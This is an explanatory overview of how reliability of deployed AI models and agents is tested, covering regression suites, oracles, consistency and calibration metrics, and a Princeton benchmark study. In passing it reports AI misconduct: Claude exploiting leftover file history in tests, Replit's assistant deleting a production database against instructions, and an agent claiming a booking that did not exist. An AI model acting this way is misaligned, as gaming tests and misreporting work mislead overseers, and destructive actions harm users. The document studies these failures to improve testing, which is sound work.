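# Testing frameworks for the reliability of deployed AI models: what they measure and how they are validated

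## What it means to test a deployed model for reliability

Reliability testing checks whether an AI model that people already use still does its job after something in it or around it has changed. For instance, an online shop may run an assistant that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The shop's engineers may reword the assistant's instructions, the supplier may replace the model with a newer one, or customers may start asking about a new product. After each change, someone has to check whether the assistant still handles the refunds and cancellations it handled before. A reliability testing framework consists of test cases, criteria for passing them, measures that summarize the results and rules for acting on those results.

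Reliability means how dependably a system does its task across repeated runs, ordinary variations of input and changes over time. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence to be valid. By that measure, an average score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for ranking models, is evidence only of capability. Whether a test measures capability or reliability affects how a team reads its results. For agents, systems in which a model takes several steps and calls other software, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates tests of what an agent can do, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from tests of what it could already do, which should pass almost every time.

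Reliability testing deals with natural variation and accidental faults, such as a customer misspelling a product name, a supplier's update, or a bug in the code that reads the model's replies. Deliberate attacks, such as a message written to trick the assistant into paying out money, belong to security testing, where the tester has to imagine an opponent searching for the worst possible input.

### The parts of a deployed system

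The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training has set. In the shop's assistant, the model receives a prompt, the shop's written instructions, before every customer message. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each next word is; at a "temperature" of zero, the model should always choose the most likely word. Tools are programs the model can call, such as the order lookup. Serving software carries requests to the machines that run the model and returns the replies. An agent also has a harness, the code that interprets the model's output, carries out tool calls and keeps track of the conversation. Harnesses can be large programs; *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness of the open-source agent OpenClaw has over 196,000 lines of code. A simple classifier that sorts incoming messages by topic has fewer parts,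 typically the weights, the code that prepares the input and a cut-off score.

Changing any of these parts makes a new version, even under the same model name, because the parts interact and nobody can predict the joint effect from the change alone. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five OpenAI models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic under four different prompts. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on 1,000 general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with one that included two worked examples. Developers who called the model by its general name got this update without notice.

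Serving software can cause similar damage even when the model itself doesn't change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs, documented by Anthropic in 2025, that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 without changing the developer interface. Routing errors alone affected up to 16% of requests. According to Pan and colleagues, test evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. Anyone who changes a prompt, model, tool or workflow therefore has to test the affected parts again.

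### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Example from the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | A fixed collection of test cases, each with an input and a pass criterion | The shop keeps 300 past customer messages, each with a note of what a correct reply must do. |
| Oracle | Whatever decides if an output passes | A script looks in the payments database for the refund that the customer was due. |
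| Regression | A loss of behaviour that an earlier version had | Last week's assistant asked for an order number before cancelling, and this week's cancels without asking. |
| Slice | A subset of test cases that share a meaningful property | The shop looks separately at all the messages written in Spanish. |
| Data shift | A difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it now receives | The test messages date from summer, and in December most customers ask about late gifts. |
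| Release gate | A rule that blocks or allows a new version on the basis of test results | A new version goes live only if it passes 95% of the refund cases. |

(Regression in this sense has nothing to do with the statistical method of the same name.)

An oracle has to check the right evidence. Anthropic points out that a flight-booking agent may announce a booking when the database holds no reservation, so an oracle that checked only the wording would pass a failure. A test case may also need more than one input. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes an IBM tool that tests for correctness with single inputs and for individual discrimination with pairs, such as two applicants who differ only in gender and should get the same decision. The paper therefore defines a test case as a set of inputs together with any reference values the verdict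 requires.

### Why ordinary software tests do not carry over unchanged

A conventional regression test gives a program an input, compares the output with the expected one and reports a fault if they differ. This works because somebody can say in advance what the program should do, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data. *The ML Test Score* (2017), by Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google, compares training to compiling a program whose source is partly code and partly data, and concludes that the data need tests as well. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) connects the problem of testing models to what Weyuker in 1982 called "non-testable" systems, where testers cannot easily determine the correct output. As a result, more of the bugs testers report are false alarms, according to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field.

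Writing the tests before the program, as many software engineers do, is also difficult with a model. Google's course for engineers, *Production ML systems*, observes that a team cannot set a test for a model's error before training because it does not yet know what error is achievable. The difficulty is greater with a model rented from a supplier, who publishes release notes but no specification of behaviour that a customer could test against. Chishti and colleagues therefore have the customer write one, a "production contract" with measurable requirements. The shop's contract could require a human to approve every refund above £100, but it could not list every acceptable way to apologise to a customer.

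A model can also reply differently to the same message. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that this makes exact matching unreliable, and that two replies can mean the same thing in different words. A test therefore has to accept many outputs, and passing once is weak evidence that the model will pass again. In a small trial with seven Claude models and 25 prompts, Chishti and colleagues ran each prompt three to five times and found that, for some prompts, the reply passed every check in one run and failed in another. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not eliminate it.

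A single failed case is not necessarily a bug. Ma and colleagues treated each pairing of their five models as a possible update and found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised overall accuracy, 87.9% still broke at least one earlier success. Treating every such case as a fault would therefore block most updates, but overall accuracy can hide losses concentrated in one kind of input. In a set of 174 GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions fell on the toxic ones, which made up 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues propose testing each slice of the data separately and counting a regression when a slice's score changes beyond a threshold. Their percentages will not transfer to current systems, because the models date from 2022 and 2023 and some of the pairings were not updates that a supplier imposed. The argument for testing by slice does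 not depend on those figures, and Muse, Briand and colleagues also make it for software-repair agents in *CASPER* (2026).

This tolerance has exceptions. The example gate in *Test Before You Deploy* requires a pass rate above 95% on code that works with databases, but perfect compliance on output format and no security violations. If the shop's assistant shows one customer another customer's address, a single case is enough for it to fail.

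Finally, a model's service can get worse even if its owner changes nothing. Customers' questions drift away from those in the test suite. Suppliers also update models silently or retire them. Four of the five models in Ma and colleagues' experiment already had a retirement date in 2024. Chishti and colleagues cite a finding that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Ma and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that the model's code formatting changed, which doesn't necessarily mean that the code itself got worse. Either way, applications that fed the output straight into another program broke.

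Such changes are hard to identify from outside. In the trial with the Claude models, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation explains it about as well.

Conventional tests are still needed because much of a deployed system is conventional code. One Google team that Breck and colleagues interviewed discovered that the thousand-line file that prepared all of its model's input had no tests.

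### One test cycle from start to finish

Suppose the shop wants to move its assistant to a newer model and begins by collecting test cases. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, using the bug tracker and support queue as sources. It also advises including situations where a behaviour should not occur. For example, an assistant that refunds everybody would score well on a suite containing only customers who deserve refunds.

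The shop then runs the old and new versions on the same cases, several times each, starting every run from a clean state. Data left over from earlier runs can make the results look better or worse than they should. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, for example, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the file history of previous attempts.

Comparing a new version's score with last month's can mislead if the test suite has changed, so it can be worth running the old version again on the current suite. In Maiorano's *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), the suite for a conversational marketing assistant grew from 59 to 133 scenarios over 38 test runs, and the success rate slipped as the cases became harder. The lower rate in later runs did not prove that the assistant had become worse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) instead keeps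 a small suite frozen, to run whenever the model, the prompt, the retrieval method or the underlying documents change. A frozen suite keeps scores comparable but goes out of date, so a team may well want both a frozen suite and a growing one.

Once the oracles have scored the outputs, the shop compares the versions, overall and slice by slice. Google advises comparing each version with the previous one to catch a sudden drop, and with a fixed minimum to catch a slow decline in which each version is only slightly worse than the last. For a single slice, Breck and colleagues give as example limits an error rate below 5% and a change of less than one percentage point from the released version. They want limits on slices because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country drops by half.

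Maiorano's gate passes a build that meets the thresholds on all five measures, which include task success and response time. It rejects a build if any measure is far off target and holds anything in between for an engineer to review. One measure is the share of answers relying on retrieved information that show their evidence. The target is 80%, and the gate rejects any build below 56%, which is 70% of that target. The gate rejected two early builds, both on this measure. The support for those rejections comes from within the method, since the gate would have let both builds through without the evidence measure. No user records show what harm the builds would have done.

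Mullen and Gunderman (2026), both engineers at Google, warn in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* against blocking a code change because of one noisy run and prefer to track pass rates over large batches. A gate that uses batch results would be consistent with that advice.

If the new model passes the gate, the shop releases it gradually. In a canary release, the old and new versions run side by side, and the new one receives a small share of the traffic, which grows as long as nothing goes wrong. The team keeps the old version ready in case it needs to switch back quickly. It also monitors the live service, because even a good test suite gives false confidence when it does not match what customers do. But monitoring reveals a problem only after some customers have met it. The team turns the failures it finds this way, and the builds that the gate held back, into new test cases, which improve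 the suite for the next change.

### From one accuracy figure to many tests

For a long time, developers usually tested a model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, examples kept out of training. In *The ML Test Score*, Breck and colleagues instead set out 28 checks, seven each for the data, the model, the infrastructure and the monitoring. A team earns half a point for a check it carries out by hand and documents, and a full point for one that runs automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a system with no monitoring checks scores zero however well its model is tested. When they surveyed 36 teams at Google, no check was used by more than 80% of them. They thought perhaps the most important check was comparing the inputs a model receives in use with those it received in training, but it was among the least common. Later work made tests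 of behaviour more specific. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, tested language models one linguistic ability at a time. From 2023, researchers such as Ma and colleagues adapted regression testing to models that a supplier can change at will.

Testing practice in 2026 varies, and people still do much of the checking. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed builders of deployed agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the 31 respondents who reported how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on human checks, 52% used another model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two variants on live traffic. The sample leans towards the researchers'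 own professional networks, so the percentages are rough. Interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which teams start with informal "vibe checks" and most are still moving from ad hoc testing to reusable frameworks.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent that serves tens of thousands of people a month. The agent's team has recorded 574 runs of a benchmark of about 520 questions. Because testing that often is expensive, the team now runs fixed subsets of the questions, balanced by difficulty.

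Researchers can read the tests of open-source projects directly. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, studied 157 agent projects and found that developers mostly test basic functions and seldom test boundary cases or failures that unfold over several tool calls. Xiong and colleagues measured ten widely used agents and found that, on average, the existing tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output and caught 34% of the small faults that the researchers planted there. Coverage varied widely, with Kimi Code's tests running 93% of those lines and RD-Agent's running 5%.

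## What the frameworks measure

Two AI models with the same average accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose two versions of a shop's assistant each settle 80% of refund requests correctly. One always fails on the same fifth of requests, say those for purchases paid partly with a gift card, and only on those. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any request. The shop can send gift-card refunds to staff and leave the rest to the first version, but it can't tell in advance which requests the second will get wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to the US standards institute's draft guidance on benchmarks, argues on these grounds that testers should have to run each task several times.

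### Passing once and passing every time

Two common measures for repeated attempts at the same task are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. An erratic model that has a 0.8 chance of success on every attempt, whatever the request, therefore has a pass@5 of 0.9997 and a pass^5 of 0.8^5, or 0.33. A predictable model that always succeeds on 80% of requests and always fails on the rest scores 0.80 on both measures, averaged over all requests.

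Pass@5 therefore favours the erratic version, while pass^5 favours the predictable one. Pass@k suits a programmer who runs a coding agent five times and keeps whichever attempt passes the tests. Pass^k is the better guide for the shop because each customer gets only one attempt.

In practice a team has to estimate p, a task's true success rate, from a few runs. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five may have a true rate of 0.8, but a task with a true rate of 0.5 also succeeds at least four times in five about 19% of the time. To estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, without assuming a value for p, a team can calculate the fraction of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for pass^2 is 0.6. The estimate for pass^5 is zero, since one of the five runs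 failed.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial process control. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way under identical conditions. Robustness is how well it copes when conditions change, and predictability is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks operating rules and how serious the consequences are. Each dimension has two to four metrics, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

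| Dimension | Metric | How the score is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| Consistency | Actions, by frequency | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Actions, by order | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
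| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average relative spread of cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
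| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
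| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity weight of the tasks that had a violation |

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A task solved in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The predictable assistant would score 1, and the erratic one would score 0.36 given enough runs.

With few runs, the score is too high on average. For example, a task whose outcome is a coin flip has a true consistency of 0, but five runs give a unanimous result 2 times in 32 (score 1), a four-to-one split 10 times in 32 (score 0.36) and a three-to-two split 20 times in 32 (score 0.04), which averages 0.2. In general, the expected excess for K runs is 4p(1 − p)/K, and a team can remove it from an average score S by calculating (K × S − 1)/(K − 1).

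An earlier version of the metric was wrong in the opposite direction. It divided the variance between runs by a quantity that was always slightly smaller, so every task with mixed results scored below zero and the software reset its score to 0. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, explains the error and credits four readers with finding it. The team says it now wants to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate a wider population. A company deciding whether to release a version cares about future runs, so the small-sample correction is worth making. Figures from before the fix, such as the 30% to 75% in the announcement *New Paper*, are too low to compare with current ones.

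One action metric compares how often an agent takes each action across runs, and the other compares the sequence of actions. Suppose the shop's assistant looks up the order, checks the policy and pays in one run, but checks the policy before looking up the order in another. The action frequencies match, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits in three steps, so the sequence score is 0.33. Princeton University's *Methodology* page restricts both comparisons to successful runs, because failed runs can differ for unrelated reasons. For resource use, a typical spread of 30% around the mean gives a score of exp(−0.3), or 0.74.

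All three robustness scores are ratios. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when customers word their requests differently, prompt robustness is 0.9. Because the ratio compares totals, an agent that fails ten tasks it had passed before the rewording, and passes ten it had failed, still gets a perfect score of 1.

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If the erratic assistant states 80% confidence for every request, its calibration is perfect, but the number doesn't help a user decide which replies to check. The team's method counts ties as half, so the assistant's discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score reflects both properties. This assistant scores 0.84, while a predictable assistant that stated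 100% on every request it was going to solve and 0% on the others would score 1.

Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics into a score for each of three dimensions. Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, with the two action metrics sharing one third of the weight. Robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the three dimension scores.

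Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score and treat it as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere cannot offset, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, those disasters would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. The safety score itself can also hide disasters. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so frequent minor violations and rare severe ones can produce the same score. A team that cares about disasters has to count severe violations separately, as the researchers also do.

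### How the researchers tested 15 models

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first is GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, from which the study uses the 165 questions in the validation split. These questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference. The second is τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, can change bookings or pay refunds, and succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The study uses only the 26 of 50 airline tasks that earlier work had verified as free of errors.

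The protocol runs each task five times at temperature zero, except on reasoning models, which do not let users set the temperature. Differences between runs of the other models therefore come from sources other than deliberate random sampling.

The prompt robustness test used GPT-4o to rewrite each task in five ways that imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The rewrites were supposed to preserve the meaning, but the only automatic check that the paper describes removed leftover formatting and very short texts. In one published example, the original question is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rewrite names Paris, which removes the first step in answering the question. Changes in accuracy may therefore partly reflect changes in difficulty rather than sensitivity to wording.

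To test robustness to faults, the researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 0.2. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, server errors 25% and rate limits 20%; the rest were network errors and damaged or empty replies. The test is milder than this failure rate suggests because, in the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. After three retries, 10.5% of the faults persist, so about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would receive such an error in roughly one task in five.

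The environment test changes how information looks without changing its content. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and the field "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber".

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this method because companies that rent a model usually cannot see its internal probabilities, and a separate judge would add cost and delay. For safety, they did use a judge, GPT-4o, which read the full record of each run, looked for violations such as an incorrect refund or a skipped identity check, and rated their severity from 0 to 10. The researchers then converted the ratings into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The conversion is lenient, since a rating of 7, which the judge's instructions describe as high, receives the medium weight of 0.5.

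### What the tests found

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. On the dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and their reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are not directly comparable, because many agents already score close to 1 for fault and environment robustness, which leaves a third of the reliability score with little room to rise. The results for individual metrics are more informative than the gap between the accuracy and reliability curves.

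The next table shows four models, with figures from five pages of Princeton University's dashboard: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the *Provider* page for Google.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Calibration | Discrimination | Compliance | Overall reliability |
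|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
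| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

**Consistency.** Agents that can solve a task often fail to solve it every time. Averaged over both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Every agent is more consistent in how often it takes each kind of action (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of its actions (0.58 to 0.78), so agents tend to choose the same kinds of step but arrange them differently. Resource use also varies, especially on GAIA, where agents use the open web. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

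Differences between individual models can rest on very few tasks. The τ-bench figures for the two OpenAI models fit three runs per task better than the five in the protocol, because 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts, and no number of successes in 130 attempts rounds to that figure. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the improvement in outcome consistency reflects a difference of one task. The small-sample correction for three runs would also lower GPT-5.5's score from 0.83 to 0.74.

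An agent that is consistently wrong can also have a high consistency score. The weakest agent on GAIA solves 12.9% of the tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 79.2%.

**Robustness.** Twelve of the 15 agents keep at least 95% of their accuracy when tool calls fail, and most cope similarly well with changed data formats. They handle reworded prompts less well, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 across both benchmarks and as low as 0.66 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than a rephrased request. The difference may be partly due to the tests, because the prompt test rewords every task while few calls in the fault test return a lasting error. The researchers' explanation for the gap between the benchmarks is more convincing. A misread request on τ-bench still leads to a narrow set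 of possible tool calls, whereas on GAIA it can start a completely different web search.

**Predictability.** Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and the researchers take this as a sign that training now reduces overconfidence. Some of the improvement comes from better accuracy alone, because an agent that always claims to be certain has a calibration score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash come close to this pattern on τ-bench, where calibration rose from 0.60 to 0.81 as accuracy rose from 59.0% to 80.8%. Discrimination stayed near 0.5 for both, so the newer model's confidence is no better at identifying failures. Discrimination did improve between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, from 0.57 to 0.72 on τ-bench.

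On GAIA, discrimination has mostly not improved, and it fell from 0.77 to 0.57 between the two Gemini Flash models. So if the shop asks the assistant how sure it is, the answers may give a fair idea of the overall failure rate without identifying which replies a person should check.

**Safety.** Newer models break fewer rules. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash committed a violation in 14% of tasks, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Incorrect charges and refunds are the most common violations across all models, and severe violations are rare. GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96 on τ-bench corresponds to a violation in about one task in 16.

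### Reliability over a stated period

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. If the shop's assistant handles 400 refunds a week and has an independent 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong, its reliability over a week is 0.999^400, or 67%. Engineers also use related measures, such as mean time between failures. None of the twelve metrics gives a number of this kind. Pass^k comes closest, but its period is a number of attempts at one task.

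Rabanser and colleagues accept the traditional definition but argue that nobody can yet apply it to agents, because it requires an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of tasks and stable operating conditions. Failure is hard to define when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route, a general agent may meet any web page or instruction, and the software and data around an agent keep changing. They present their metrics as a first measurable step towards a formal treatment, not a substitute for one, and point out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects before it had mature formal models.

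This argument is strongest for general-purpose agents and weaker for narrow tasks such as handling a shop's refunds. The shop has a log of customer requests, can define a wrong refund, and knows how many refunds it handles in a week, so it could estimate a traditional failure rate, at least until the system next changes.

Pan and colleagues keep the traditional definition of reliability and adapt its parts to AI. Depending on the system, engineers may count failures per mile driven, hour of work or tool call. They cannot calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without knowing the total miles, hours or calls. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting whether all of k attempts succeeded, which is the idea behind pass^k.

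The survey adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions. Recoverability is the ability to return to a sound state after a failure, for example by reversing a duplicate refund. Governability is people's ability to restrict and stop the system, through controls such as permission checks that an agent cannot waive and a switch to shut it down. An agent could score well on all twelve Princeton metrics and still leave the shop with no way to undo its mistakes.

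The survey also sets a stricter standard for success. It counts a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and treats it as a success when a system notices a gap in its evidence and hands the case to a person. τ-bench judges success only by the final state of the database. Rabanser and colleagues use a compliance check that catches some good results reached by bad means, but they have no general test of the reasoning.

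### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Two agents with equal accuracy below 100% can fail in very different ways, like the two versions of the shop's assistant. An agent that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim certainty each time, so a critic could conclude that developers should simply make agents more capable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy, but reply that agents remain far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

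The mathematics partly supports the critic. At an average accuracy of 80%, outcome consistency can lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but at 95% it cannot fall below 0.81, so the outcomes of more accurate agents can vary less. Even high accuracy may not be enough for a system that acts many times without supervision. An agent with a 99% chance of success on each attempt has only a 37% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row.

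Consistency is also not always desirable. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas does not want the same list every time, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked. In their reply, Rabanser and colleagues say that users of the framework can reweight a dimension, leave it out or treat it only as a diagnostic. The shop might require the same decision for identical refund requests but ignore the order of the assistant's lookups unless an auditor has to follow them.

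This flexibility makes the overall score less meaningful, because the choice of weights can decide which agent ranks higher. On GAIA, an agent that solves only 25.7% of the tasks has an overall reliability of 0.82, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 0.79, mainly because it is more consistent. If predictability counted for 60% and the other two dimensions for 20% each, GPT-5.5 would lead 0.79 to 0.78. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of metrics and weights is subjective, and advise teams to look at the individual metrics that matter for their application. Teams deciding whether to release an agent can avoid weights by setting a minimum for each relevant metric, alongside accuracy.

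Another limitation is that the researchers used only one harness for each benchmark. They concede that a different harness could produce a qualitatively different reliability profile, and they plan to test agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. They also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The published scores therefore hold only for the harnesses and settings the researchers used.

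There is also little evidence so far that these scores predict failures in use. Rabanser and colleagues match their metrics to three real incidents, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They conclude that systematic testing could have revealed each weakness before release, but they only compared descriptions of the incidents with the metrics and did not run the tests on the systems involved.

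## How test cases and pass criteria are built

A reliability score depends on which cases a team runs and what it counts as a pass. A team that writes its own tests has to find cases that cover what can go wrong and give each case a criterion that separates good outputs from bad.

### Where test cases come from

The shop can write test cases from its own rules and from an analysis of what could go badly wrong. These cases can cover a serious failure before it happens, such as a £5,000 refund for a £50 order. However, they miss anything their writers do not imagine, and invented customers may well write more clearly than real ones.

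Recorded traffic is closer to real use. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes NL2Test, a tool that builds regression tests for software made of many small services. An engineer describes a scenario in ordinary language, and the tool drafts a test from that description and the traffic recorded during the scenario. The engineer then reviews the draft. The obstacles included irrelevant traffic in the recordings, outdated documentation and values that one request passes on to the next. The shop would have similar trouble if it replayed a conversation about an order that no longer exists. Traffic also contains few examples of rare requests, and a log contains only the old assistant's reply, which may have been wrong.

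Past incidents provide realistic cases that clearly matter, but each one records a fault somebody has already noticed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-hour session with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment analysis service, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The team routinely added examples to its benchmarks after fixing bugs, yet in the session it devised about 30 new tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

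A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", which a program fills from word lists. Five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns give 1,000 sentences, including "I didn't love the food". All of them share one structure, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the model can handle negation in a rambling complaint.

Teams can also transform inputs they already have. AITEST, the IBM tool that Aggarwal and colleagues built, adds typing errors to sentences, changes their tense, or translates them into another language and back. It found faults in all six text models it tested for clients. Haldar, Vijaykeerthy and Saha extended the tool to images and speech in *Automated Testing of AI Models* (2021). Zooming in on pictures and blurring them lowered a standard image classifier's accuracy from 92.1% to 82.1%, and wind noise changed the transcript of "I need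 a minute" to "I need a man". Transformed inputs stay close to the originals, so they miss new topics. A transformation can also change the correct answer, as when rotating a handwritten 6 turns it into a 9.

Finally, a program or another model can generate cases. For models that use tabular data, AITEST builds a decision tree that imitates the model and generates inputs for every path through the tree. On average, these inputs covered 50% more paths than random data did. Language models can also write test cases, but they may copy the fault that the test should catch. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examined tests that language models wrote for software changes. The method for generating these tests assumes that each change does what its programmer intended, and the tests enforced the faulty behaviour for 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults.

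### Four kinds of oracle

A reference answer is the simplest oracle. It works well when a task has one correct label, and for longer answers it can list the facts that a reply must contain. It fails when several answers are right but the test accepts only one. For instance, a model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I could correctly reply "son" or "successor". Reference answers can also be wrong. One example from Ribeiro and colleagues gives "negative" as the expected label for "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes.", which is presumably a mistake.

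An executed check runs something and inspects the result. For example, Muse and colleagues judge a coding agent by applying its patch to the software and counting it as a success only if every test for the issue passes. Such a check misses errors in anything it does not inspect. A script that confirms a £40 refund in the shop's database will pass an assistant that paid the wrong customer, unless the script also compares the names. A test can also be based on faulty behaviour. It then fails when somebody fixes the software, and a developer has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

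A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. The shop may not know the ideal reply to a complaint, but it knows that the refund should be the same if the customer writes the complaint in capitals. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed this method of testing in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to determine (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). One relation can be used to test a model on any number of unlabelled inputs.

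Some relations require the result to change. For models that forecast a series of numbers, AITEST adds a constant ten times the range of the training data, which should make the forecast much worse. If it does not, the model is probably rescaling its inputs internally, and AITEST reports a failure.

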